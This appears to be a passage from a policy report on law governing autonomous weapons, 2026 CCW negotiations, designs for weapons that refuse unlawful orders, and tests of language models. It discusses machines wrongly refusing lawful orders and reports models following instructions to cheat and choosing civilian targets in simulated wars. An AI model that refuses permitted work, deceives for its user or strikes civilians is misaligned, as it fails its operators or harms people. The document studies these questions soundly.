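Two articles of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on targeting, are central to the case for existing law. Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine, before the weapon enters service, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. If government lawyers found that the major's tank-hunting drone couldn't tell a tank from a tractor, they could reject it or approve it only for places without farms. A written limit like that would also give the captain a solid reason to object if the major sent the drone over farmland. But Article 36 doesn't oblige states to publish their reviews, and no outside body checks them. The United States never joined the Protocol, though its own policy requires legal reviews.

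Article 57 applies to each attack and contains the duties of precaution described earlier. Its clause on cancelling or suspending an attack doesn't specify who must act, so it presumably covers anyone able to stop the attack, including the captain, though nobody can stop it if the drone has lost its link.

Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) made an influential case against a ban on autonomous weapons in *Out of the Loop*, written while both taught at the US Naval War College. Responding to a 2012 Human Rights Watch report, they argued that it confused unlawful weapons with unlawful uses of weapons. Biological weapons are unlawful even against enemy troops, whereas a rifle is a lawful weapon that someone can use to murder a prisoner. A weapon is unlawful in itself if, for example, it by its nature causes unnecessary suffering or nobody can aim it at a specific military target.

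Schmitt and Thurnher's main example is the Scud missile, which Iraq fired at cities in the 1991 Gulf War. The missile was too inaccurate for that use to be lawful, but Iraq could lawfully have fired it at troops in open desert. By the same reasoning, an autonomous weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers at all may still be lawful if an army uses it against tanks in a remote desert or warships use it on the high seas far from shipping routes. They also argue that a ban would be premature and might deprive armies of a weapon that harms fewer civilians than existing ones.

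This account of what the law already prohibits is convincing, but it can't show that states should leave the law unchanged, because treaties often prohibit things that used to be lawful. The claim that a ban is premature has also become less convincing. It rested on the assumption that no fully autonomous weapon had gone beyond the design stage, which was already doubtful in 2013 because of Israel's Harpy.

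The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants new rules that go beyond existing law. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it supports a prohibition on using autonomous weapons when their effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. It also asks states to ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of unlawful killing, because the people it detects may be civilians, wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC also worries that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire these weapons.

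The ICRC would restrict all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. A tank remains a military object, whereas a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians by the afternoon.

Schmitt and Thurnher's desert tanks would be permitted targets under the ICRC's rule, so the two positions are closer than the word "ban" suggests. They differ most over whether autonomous weapons may target people. Even a desert with no civilians may contain soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A tank's crew may also want to surrender, so the ICRC's rule does not eliminate the risk of unlawful killing. It is best understood as a way to reduce that risk, because a machine can recognise a tank more reliably than it can recognise a surrender.

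### A forum that works by consensus

The negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980. Its protocols restrict or prohibit weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, at first informally and later in a group of governmental experts. According to Khaama Press, the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new rule.

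The consensus rule makes progress slow, but it keeps the main military powers involved. States that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions eventually negotiated separate treaties elsewhere, and the United States joined neither.

From 2024 to 2026 the expert group met for 30 days under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. Its task was to agree on "elements of an instrument", the parts of a possible agreement, without deciding whether that agreement would be binding.

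### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The group adopted its elements by consensus on the night of 4–5 September. The elements are not binding, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

The elements define a lethal autonomous weapon system by its capabilities, not its purpose. Just before the adoption, in den Bosch explained how the definition treats groups of targets, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. A "specific group of targets" is one that people have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. If people give the weapon only a category and it finds the objects, the definition still covers it. The major's drone, which looks for any armoured vehicle in a valley, is therefore an autonomous weapon. This distinction is close to the American one between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

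The experts' most detailed work was on the human role. The December 2025 version of their working draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures to achieve it. The table applies four of these measures to the major's drone.

| Measure in the December 2025 draft | What it could mean in the valley |
| --- | --- |
| A responsible chain of command and control, in which a human assesses the legal obligations | The major, or another person, judges whether the mission is lawful, including what the drone may select and hit |
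| Effects that the users can anticipate and control, through limits on targets, time, area and number of attacks | Armoured vehicles only, for two hours, in one valley, with at most three strikes |
| No significant change to the mission's parameters by the system without human intervention | The drone may not move on to the next valley by itself |
| Timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself | The captain can switch the drone off, or it shuts down after two hours |

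Because the last measure says "and/or", a state could satisfy it with a timer alone, and the captain would then have no way to stop the drone if a school bus entered the valley after ten minutes. The draft also says only that states "should" take these measures.

States weakened the text further in the final week. On 3 September the chair, Robert in den Bosch, said he had removed a paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring and transferring unlawful weapons, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, and he thought "should" might weaken duties that states already had.

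States including Russia and the United States insisted on other cuts. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The loss of predictability is probably the most serious for commanders. The major can hardly anticipate what his drone will do if its makers don't have to show that it is predictable.

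The adopted elements still require human judgement and include measures for exercising it. The reference to the chain of command probably remains too, since it was in the draft that Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt that week and the organisation does not list it among the cuts.

The word order may also have changed. Both in den Bosch and the Turkish delegate refer in the transcripts to "control and human judgment", whereas the December draft had "human judgement and control". The difference may be only stylistic, but a government could read the newer phrase as requiring human judgement without necessarily requiring human control.

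Türkiye also stated for the record that it would join the consensus only on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations and don't require constant, direct human control. Other governments may interpret the elements differently, but they can't claim that everyone agreed to a stricter reading.

### The Review Conference in November

The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November to decide what to do with the elements. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument. Nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of binding negotiations, according to a summary reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Khaama Press reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal.

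Russia had given its reasons at a preparatory meeting in September, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions, believed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. Reuters reports that the United States likewise prefers national guidelines to binding international rules.

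The proposal's sponsors included three members of the European Union. Austria had warned bluntly in September that another mandate for discussion would not settle the remaining disputes. France was more cautious that month, accepting the elements but reminding delegates that they were not a treaty and that the group had no mandate to negotiate one.

The parties compromised by agreeing to "develop" an instrument after some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", the conference's president said, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Anews reports that the expert group now has two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

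Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", and the ICRC called it a missed opportunity. The group must now draft an instrument and not just its elements, which is a modest advance. But the states that blocked a treaty mandate in 2026 can also block a binding protocol in 2028.

### Votes and pledges outside the convention

The treaty's supporters have larger majorities at the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in its First Committee, which handles disarmament, according to an ICRC statement quoted by Anews. The ICRC says the resolution called for negotiating "an instrument", a term that leaves open whether the result must be binding. This may help explain why the resolution attracted more support than the treaty proposal in Geneva. The vote is not binding, and a treaty negotiated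 through the Assembly would bind only the states that joined it.

Two resolutions from December 2025 covered military AI more broadly. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records a vote of 167 to 5 for a resolution on AI in the military domain, with the United States, Russia and Israel among those voting against. The resolution only convened informal talks, but its subject is broad enough to cover target-nomination software, which the Geneva elements leave out unless it is part of a weapon.

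The other resolution called for human control over nuclear command systems and passed by 118 votes to 9. Britain and France voted against it even though both had pledged in 2022 to keep humans in nuclear decisions. They may have objected to other parts of the text, such as its support for the total elimination of nuclear weapons.

In 2023, the United States launched a voluntary alternative, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states have endorsed it, though not Russia or China. Endorsing states agree that they should keep military AI within a responsible human chain of command and control, train personnel to limit automation bias, and be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. These commitments would help the captain if her army kept them, but no outside body checks whether it does.

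### What the texts mean for refusal

The drafting history suggests that the phrase "responsible human chain of command" is meant to keep people answerable. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* describes an earlier summary of the talks, which refers to responsible command and control "by human operators" and commanders. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) likewise insists that chains of command must always be human. On this view, a machine cannot be a commander or take over a commander's responsibility, but it may still have built-in limits that lead it to decline orders, even though a chain of command depends on obedience.

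The December draft encourages some limits that would make a weapon stop. If a colonel sets a geographical boundary for a drone and the drone does not cross it when a major orders it to, the drone is enforcing a decision made higher up the chain of command.

A drone that stopped because of its own legal assessment would fit the draft less well, because the draft gives that assessment to a human and states that humanitarian law imposes obligations on states and people, "not on machines". It also forbids the system to change its mission significantly without human intervention. The drafters were probably thinking of a weapon that expands its mission, but a weapon that abandons its mission has arguably changed it too. A government opposed to machine refusal could therefore use this wording against it, though the draft does not ban such machines outright.

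The draft does less for a person who refuses to launch a weapon. If a person must assess whether an attack is lawful, that person must in principle be able to conclude that it isn't. But the draft doesn't protect the captain from punishment if she reaches that conclusion and the major disagrees. The closest provision requires states to have internal mechanisms for reporting and investigating incidents that may have broken the law. She could use them to report a strike that may have been unlawful, but they wouldn't protect her for refusing to launch the weapon.

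The expert group could add such protection by 2028, for example by forbidding states to punish anyone who in good faith suspends an autonomous attack that appears unlawful. The clause would pass only if none of the 128 parties objected. In the 1970s, a proposal to protect soldiers who refused to commit grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions failed to win even two-thirds of the vote.

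## Proposals for weapons that refuse orders, and military objections

Treaties are unlikely to protect a captain who refuses an order, so some engineers and lawyers have proposed a different safeguard, a machine that can refuse orders. Their designs differ in what triggers a refusal and whether a person can overrule it. Several of the strongest military objections apply mainly to machines that nobody can overrule.

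### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known design is Ronald Arkin's, from his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. He puts a program called the ethical governor between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out. It works roughly like this:

1. The system turns sensor readings and mission data into statements, such as "the target is an armoured vehicle" or "the target is in a cemetery".
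2. The governor compares these statements with coded prohibitions from the law of war and the rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the attack.
3. It then looks for a positive instruction to attack this kind of target. Without one, the weapon holds fire even if the attack would be lawful.
4. Finally, it searches the available munitions and firing positions for a combination that achieves the military aim with the least expected harm to civilians. If every combination would do too much harm, it blocks the attack.

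In one of Arkin's simulations, the governor stopped an uncrewed aircraft from firing on enemy fighters who had gathered in a cemetery. His design also lets people override a refusal if they accept responsibility for doing so.

The governor depends on the statements it receives. If the targeting program has labelled an apartment block a command post, the governor lets the strike go ahead, because none of its rules forbids attacking a command post. It can detect when a commander ignores something in the data, but it can't detect that the data is wrong.

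Writing the rules is also hard. Schieman, in *LAWS and the Law*, names three difficulties: the rules are of different kinds, their words vary in meaning, and applying them can require reasoning about the whole situation. An engineer can easily code "no attacks within 200 metres of this hospital", but not "no excessive harm". Schieman has some sympathy for the reply that commanders care only that the machine behaves lawfully, not whether it follows explicit rules. Engineers might get that behaviour by training a system on examples, but users would then find it harder to predict when the system will refuse.

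According to an essay published by the Dakota Digital Academy, Arkin's main point is that human soldiers commit war crimes alarmingly often, so an autonomous weapon need only do better than the average soldier. For a program that can only block attacks, the fair comparison is between soldiers who have the program and soldiers who don't, including the lawful attacks it wrongly blocks.

### Grimal and Pollard's robot rules of engagement

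Grimal and Pollard go further than Arkin and want software to check commanders' orders as well as a weapon's own proposals. Under their "robot rules of engagement", the software runs several independent checks on an order. It first authenticates the order, then checks whether the target is military, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether the attackers have taken all practicable precautions. Next, it compares the order with treaties, customary law, national doctrine and the rules of engagement, and checks for signs that the commander acted out of revenge or fear. If the order passes, the software must let it through, though it can keep checking during the attack.

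When a check fails, the software can respond in three ways. In a passive refusal, it notifies the person who gave the order of what is wrong and lets them give a similar order again. In an active refusal, it rejects the order at once but still accepts similar ones. A preventative refusal also blocks similar orders in future.

Grimal and Pollard apply the rules to a landmine (which can't refuse anything), a dogfight, an order to extract information "by any means necessary", and a nuclear launch. In the launch scenario, two nuclear powers are at war and the president of one orders a strike. The order reaches a submarine commander and a general in charge of several other launch sites, and then all communications fail. The target could be a naval base, with the software aboard the submarine.

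The president's personal code authenticates the order, but it doesn't show whether the president is sane or being blackmailed. Grimal and Pollard concede that this would be difficult to determine aboard a submarine. Major Hering asked much the same question in 1973.

The naval base is a military target, so the order passes that check. If the evidence showed that the order's target was the civilian population, the software would refuse it.

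Grimal and Pollard say that the software might have to treat the launch as proportionate once the strategic command has authorised it and all the damage the command expects. The software would then be using the command's answer to the hardest legal question in the scenario.

The check on precautions has more effect. If another weapon would achieve a similar result, the software should stop the launch, at least until it has more information. But if, before communications failed, the software had concluded that the state had tried every other appropriate method, it would let the launch proceed. It would also check the special rules for nuclear weapons and look for signs that someone had tampered with the order.

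For nuclear launches, Grimal and Pollard recommend passive refusal, in which the software gives a word of caution similar to a gut feeling. That fits their view that humans will keep control of strategic decisions, but it works badly in their own scenario. Communications are down, so the software can't warn the president and the decision falls to the submarine commander. The software then prevents an unlawful launch only if the commander is willing to refuse. Meanwhile, the general may already have launched from his other sites. This supports their suggestion that the check should happen as high in the chain of command as possible, perhaps even in the briefcase that the president uses to authorise a launch.

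They also suggest that their rules might have saved Iran Air Flight 655, because the software might have detected the airliner's civilian signal. The Aegis system did record that signal. A check that used the Aegis data might well have prevented the launch, but one that relied on the crew's "F-14" label would have allowed it.

### Guide dogs and household robots

Researchers on civilian robots have thought more about what should happen after a refusal. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, starts from the guide dog, which is trained to disobey a command to walk into traffic. In her model, a machine keeps a standing goal, interprets the immediate instruction, infers the plan behind it and checks whether that plan conflicts with the goal or the instruction. If it does, the machine may ask a question, suggest another plan or, if necessary, override the command.

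In the captain's case, the standing goal might be to spare civilians, and the order is meant to disable an enemy headquarters. If the headquarters staff have driven away, the software could suggest following their vehicles. Most commanders would probably welcome that, and a good captain would suggest it herself. But a guide dog and its owner share the goal of getting the owner across safely. A major who wants to kill the families in the building doesn't share the goal of sparing civilians, so an alternative plan won't satisfy him.

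Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that a machine should always give its reasons for refusing, and that those reasons should determine whether its user can overrule the refusal. The table applies some of their categories to the strike.

| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The task is impossible | No | The drone doesn't have enough fuel |
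| Danger to the user | Yes | The blast might reach the captain's own position |
| Danger to the surroundings | No | Families live in the building |
| Danger to the machine | In an emergency | Air defences protect the building |
| Illegality | Yes | The attack would break the law of war |

To override a refusal based on illegality, the user must understand that a violation will occur and accept liability for it. Slavkovik and colleagues illustrate this with a robot taxi that refuses to make an illegal U-turn. The scheme suits taxis better than weapons. It doesn't let users override a refusal based on danger to the surroundings, but an attack on families is both dangerous in this way and illegal, so both rules apply. A weapon is also supposed to damage its surroundings, so a strict ban on overriding refusals based on danger would stop most lawful attacks. The major also can't free the captain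 from criminal responsibility by accepting liability himself.

### AI agents that obey the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to refuse to break important laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, even when their principals tell them to. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which would be loyal to their principals even when an instruction was illegal. They are especially concerned about AI agents that work for governments, because a government could use software that obeys illegal orders to replace officials who might refuse them.

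An army that adopted this idea would still have to decide how clearly unlawful an order must be before the software refuses it. Software that refused only manifestly unlawful orders, which most soldiers must also refuse, would rarely refuse and would carry out orders of doubtful legality. If it also refused every order it classified as probably unlawful, it would have more independence than most armies give a captain.

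Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the values and priorities that the company wants its models to have. It says that Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. The reasoning is close to the argument about soldiers as a check on rulers. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the power is accountable, and whether the action is open or concealed.

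The constitution also limits how Claude may refuse. Claude can object openly and decline to take part, but it should not lie, sabotage the work or resist being shut down. General Xu Qinxian refused in a similar way in 1989, when he wouldn't command his troops but didn't try to stop them. This kind of refusal would matter a great deal if Claude were the only obstacle to an unlawful order, but much less if the major could give the job to another model.

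The comparison with soldiers concerns seizures of power, so Claude could not use it to decide what to do about the captain's apartment block. In the constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude to weigh other serious harms, but the document covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it. The constitution describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, and only tests can show whether a model behaves that way.

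### How often a refusal would be right

With most of these designs, wrongful refusals can outnumber correct ones if unlawful orders are rare. Suppose an armed force issues 100,000 orders, 100 of them unlawful. A system that catches 95% of the unlawful orders and wrongly refuses 5% of the lawful ones would refuse 95 unlawful orders and 4,995 lawful ones, so only about 2% of its refusals would be correct.

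This happens because lawful orders are much more common than unlawful ones. If *p* is the share of orders that are unlawful, *c* the share of unlawful orders that the system catches, and *f* the share of lawful orders that it wrongly refuses, then the share of refusals that are correct is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The table shows how this share changes.

| Unlawful orders per 100,000 | Unlawful orders caught | Lawful orders wrongly refused | Total refusals | Refusals that are correct |
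| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 95% | 5% | 5,090 | 2% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 5% | 5,095 | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% | 1,098 | 9% |
| 100 | 95% | 0.1% | 195 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 5% | 5,900 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 5% | 14,000 | 68% |

Catching nearly all the unlawful orders would hardly raise the share of refusals that are correct. Reducing wrongful refusals would raise it far more, but for half of all refusals to be correct, the system could wrongly refuse only about one lawful order in 1,050. It would need that accuracy in war, when sensors fail and the enemy is trying to deceive it.

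The last two rows suggest that refusal works better where unlawful orders are more common. A military could reserve it, for example, for orders to attack a site on a no-strike list or to fire on a crowd in its own capital. Nobody knows what share of such orders is unlawful, but it is probably much higher than one in a thousand.

A system can be useful even if most of its refusals are wrong. The first system in the table blocks about 53 lawful orders for each unlawful order it stops. That might be acceptable if each wrongful refusal delayed a supply convoy by an hour and each correct one prevented a massacre, but it would be intolerable if the lawful orders were to shoot down incoming missiles.

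### When asking works better

The system could instead pause each doubtful order and refer it to a person. Suppose that reviewers cancel 80% of the unlawful orders they see and 2% of the lawful ones. Of the 5,090 orders the first system flags, they would cancel 76 unlawful orders and about 100 lawful ones. Compared with outright refusal, this would let through 19 more unlawful orders and about 4,895 more lawful ones. Outright refusal would be better only if stopping one more unlawful order were worth blocking about 258 lawful ones.

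Reviewing all these orders at five minutes each would take about 424 hours. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, a paper from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, concedes that human involvement may cause delay but argues that the extra time can improve discernment. That seems right for a planned strike on a building. It is less convincing for the Australian commander described in The Cove, who has ninety seconds to act on an AI system's target recommendation.

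If only about one alert in 54 is correct, a tired officer could also learn to dismiss them all, and the 80% figure would then be far too optimistic. The right reviewer depends on the reason for the order. Asking the major is enough if he has overlooked the families in the building, but if he knows about them and wants to attack anyway, the software needs to refer the order to the colonel or a legal adviser.

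Querying an order fails when there is no time, when communications are down, or when everyone who could answer is part of the crime. Outright refusal is most defensible in the last case, but a system would rarely be able to tell when everyone was complicit.

### Objections that an override mostly answers

Armies value unity of command, the principle that one commander should have the authority to direct all the forces working towards an objective. A machine that can veto orders seems to create a second commander, but software doesn't create one if it only enforces a limit set further up the chain of command, such as a boundary a colonel sets for a drone.

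Software that makes its own legal judgement is harder to reconcile with unity of command. If the colonel can override it, the software works much like a rule that requires her approval, and the objection is much weaker. But it then won't stop an unlawful order that she supports. Likewise, any arrangement that leaves the final decision to the highest commander can't restrain that commander.

A related objection is that programmers would impose their own values on lawful authorities. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, warn that a supplier can shape military decisions by building refusals into a model or by changing the model in an update. The military may not be able to find out why a model refused. They propose that the state should control the refusal rules, treat commercial models as replaceable parts, and be able to return to an earlier version. The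 paper does not test whether this design works.

Having officers and ministers write the refusal rules is a good answer to the complaint about suppliers, because they have more authority than a software company to decide how an army fights. But it doesn't protect anyone from the state itself, which could delete the rules. A legislature could make deleting them harder by writing some of them into law and requiring a second institution, such as a court, to approve changes.

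Commanders may also object that nobody can be punished when a machine wrongly refuses. The navy could reprimand the captain of the *Stark*, but reprimanding software for withholding the ship's fire would have been pointless. Grimal and Pollard say the simple answer is to reprogram the machine, and they doubt that losing leave or pay would motivate it. Reprogramming could prevent another wrongful refusal, but it would not hold anyone responsible for the first.

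The objection that a weapon might wrongly refuse an order is serious because such refusals can lead to deaths. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a US military study centre in Hawaii, argues that restraint can raise ethical problems of its own, and that a commander who avoids a more precise AI-enabled option accepts avoidable harm. An override helps because it makes a particular person responsible for letting a refusal stand, provided they had enough time and information to decide. Without an override, only the people who designed, approved or deployed the system can be held responsible.

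In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose registering each AI system to an identified person or organisation and checking its actions against machine-readable legal instruments as it runs. This could show who was answerable for a rule that blocked an order, but not whether the rule was a good one.

### Objections that an override leaves standing

Troops make plans that depend on weapons firing when ordered. Suppose a platoon is about to cross a street under covering fire, and the weapon pauses to check whether a nearby building is a clinic. The captain may be able to override it in ten seconds, but by then the platoon may be in the open. If most refusals are mistaken, as in the first row of the table, commanders will also start to override them by habit or leave the weapon behind.

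Grimal and Pollard compare their checks to an aircraft's anti-stall mechanism, which corrects a pilot's mistakes. They note that a faulty anti-stall system led to the grounding of the Boeing 737 Max. Pilots could disable that system, but two crews still lost control of their aircraft, and 346 people died. An override is therefore not enough if the people using it don't understand what the machine is doing or have too little time to respond.

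The best reply is that the check can happen earlier. Software could examine the fire plan the night before and flag the clinic while the platoon was still in camp. During the attack, the weapon would stop only under a few conditions that the soldiers already knew. Human soldiers also freeze or refuse unpredictably, so no army has perfectly reliable fire now.

Enemies could also create the conditions that make a weapon refuse. If a drone never attacks vehicles marked with a red cross, an unscrupulous enemy will paint red crosses on its trucks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that manipulated data and inputs can turn an opponent's reliance on autonomy into a vulnerability. The warning is about autonomy in general, but it applies to refusal too.

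Enemies already deceive human soldiers in this way, and the law requires attackers to consider civilians even when the enemy illegally uses them as shields. So a weapon that holds fire because real children are present is sometimes doing what the law requires. The new problem is that thousands of drones may run the same software, so a trick that works on one will work on all of them. An enemy could find such tricks by watching which drones turn back.

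An override helps here only if the person using it has better information than the drone. Keeping the refusal conditions secret would also help, but the soldiers who depend on the drones need to know them. Narrow conditions are easier to explain to soldiers, but also easier for an enemy to learn. Refusal is a poor fit for a gun defending a ship, where a few seconds' delay can be fatal. It is a better fit for a planned strike, where a person has time to look again.

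### A commander who has not chosen to obey

Arthur Holland Michel, in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, a 2026 essay, raises an objection that would apply even if machines never refused a lawful order. He notes that many people who worry about autonomous weapons support machine refusal, sometimes without realising it, because they call for fail-safes and self-destruct mechanisms. Amnesty International objects to autonomous weapons partly because they can't refuse an illegal order. His argument is roughly this:

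1. A person complies with the law only if they can choose to follow it or break it.
2. A machine that blocks unlawful attacks takes that choice away.
3. So a commander whom the machine stops has neither complied with the law nor broken it.
4. The accepted standards for using autonomous weapons lawfully require people to be capable of complying.
5. So the better a machine is at enforcing the law, the harder it becomes for its user to meet those standards.

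Holland Michel acknowledges that the practical consequences may be indistinguishable from those of deliberate compliance. This is a large concession, because the families in the building survive either way and would probably care more about that than about the major's agency.

The third step is also doubtful. The Rome Statute punishes attempted crimes, including those that fail because of circumstances independent of the person's intentions. If the major knew that the building contained only civilians and ordered the strike anyway, a court might convict him of an attempted war crime, provided he had gone far enough before the weapon stopped him. If he honestly believed that the building was a headquarters, he was trying to comply with the law and the weapon corrected his mistake.

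A machine that can only block attacks stops a commander from carrying out attacks it considers unlawful, but leaves him free to spare lawful targets. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue that people must keep this freedom to show more restraint than the law demands, because the law of war permits attacks on legitimate targets but doesn't require them. They object to autonomous weapons partly because such weapons would systematically use all the force the law allows.

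Holland Michel's argument is more persuasive as a warning about habits. A major who expects the software to stop unlawful attacks may stop asking whether his orders are lawful and take the lack of a refusal as permission, much as some staff at US Central Command reportedly relied on Maven to flag old intelligence. If the system misses 5% of unlawful orders, those orders are most likely to be carried out when the officer has stopped checking for them.

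An override restores the major's choice, but also lets him carry out the unlawful attack. Another option is to make him record his own legal assessment, with reasons, before the software shows its result. He would then have to decide whether the attack was lawful without knowing whether the software would stop him, and investigators could later compare his assessment with the software's result.

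## Tests of language models given unlawful or dangerous orders

A major who relies on software to stop unlawful attacks needs to know how often it would stop one. In tests, language models refuse most openly criminal requests, but they carry out most instructions to cheat and sometimes choose civilian targets in simulated wars. They also refuse to answer many questions that soldiers have good reason to ask.

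### Instructions to cheat

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave people and language models the same kinds of dishonest instruction. The task was cheating for small sums of money, so the study is only indirect evidence about orders to kill.

In the main experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for an agent who would report ten die rolls on their behalf. Each reported roll paid from one cent for a one to six cents for a six, so lying was profitable. Another 975 people acted as agents and earned more if they followed their instructions. The researchers also passed instructions to GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3.

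When the instruction was to cheat fully, Llama complied 79% of the time and the other three models 98%. In a second game, where agents declared income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, the models complied with about 60% of the fully dishonest instructions. Human agents complied with about 25% to 40% across the two games, although refusing cost them money. In the die-roll game, the gap between people and models remained when each received the instructions meant for the other, so differences in wording don't explain it.

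How often people comply depends on the setting, however. No one supervised the human agents in person, whereas most of Milgram's volunteers obeyed to the end with an experimenter in the room. Soldiers under command might comply more often than these human agents did, which would narrow the gap between humans and models.

Köbis and colleagues then tried three safeguards: a general reminder about honesty, a task-specific reminder that misreporting the die is dishonest, and a ban on misreporting it. They put each message either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the user's instruction. The ban at the end of the user's instruction worked best, but safeguards that reduced cheating usually didn't eliminate it. In the tax game, the task-specific reminder had no detectable effect when placed in the standing instructions.

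The most effective safeguard requires someone to foresee the specific wrongful act, forbid it explicitly, and attach the ban to each instruction. This is awkward for an army, which would prefer to write its rules once and apply them to every order.

In the same paper, people were less honest when they gave instructions to a machine. When participants reported their own die rolls, 95% were honest. That fell to about 75% when they had to write explicit rules for a machine, and to about 15% when they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A commander could similarly set a targeting program to produce as many targets as possible without ordering anything unlawful. The captain who received the long list of doubtful targets would then have no unlawful order to refuse.

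### Requests to break the law of war

Models refuse much more reliably when a request is openly criminal. In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) wrote 322 requests that violate the customary law of war, such as asking which tactics would best terrorise a population. Refusal rates across eight models ranged from 88.8% (Mistral Large) to 100% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also one of the models that carried out 98% of the instructions to cheat on die rolls.

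Most of the models often refused without giving a reason. OpenAI's o3-mini refused 99% of the requests but gave a reason in fewer than 8% of cases. A standing instruction to mention the relevant law made some models explain their refusals much more often, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of explained refusals from about 25% to 98%. Explanations would matter to the captain because she can't tell from a bare refusal whether the model has detected a school or only reacted to a word.

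These refusal rates probably overstate how well the models would recognise unlawful orders in practice. Each request stood alone and had an obvious unlawful purpose, whereas the captain's order names a building that a program has labelled a command post. Mavi and colleagues also found weaknesses when requests used technical language or asked for computer code. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) calls the results encouraging but warns that models may not keep refusing in longer exchanges, under deliberate manipulation or when used more autonomously.

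### Choosing targets in a simulated war

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested which targets models choose on their own. Each simulation was an air war among six invented countries, all run by the same model. In each of 14 turns, every country chose up to three actions from a list of 30. Half of the listed actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as power plants and railway stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Each model played 30 times, with the war set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

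The first two measures count strikes on civilian and dual-use targets. Two more use casualty figures from past attacks to estimate the average and the worst civilian harm from those strikes.

| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
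| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Strikes on dual-use targets can be lawful, so the strikes on civilian targets are clearer evidence of wrongdoing. An ordinary soldier would know that an order to bomb a "civilian hospital" with no stated military use was unlawful, and the models were given that label.

The rates are low compared with chance, so the models avoided civilian targets most of the time. In each simulation, six countries take three actions in each of 14 turns, which makes 252 choices. Random picks from the list would include 42 civilian strikes on average. But the strikes were concentrated in some of the simulations. Dividing the average number of civilian strikes by the share of simulations that had any gives roughly five per affected simulation for all three models. The models seem to have differed more in how many of their simulations included civilian strikes than in the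 number of strikes in those simulations.

Estimated casualties per civilian or dual-use strike also rose as the wars went on, from an average of 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a model that looks careful at the start of an exercise may not remain so.

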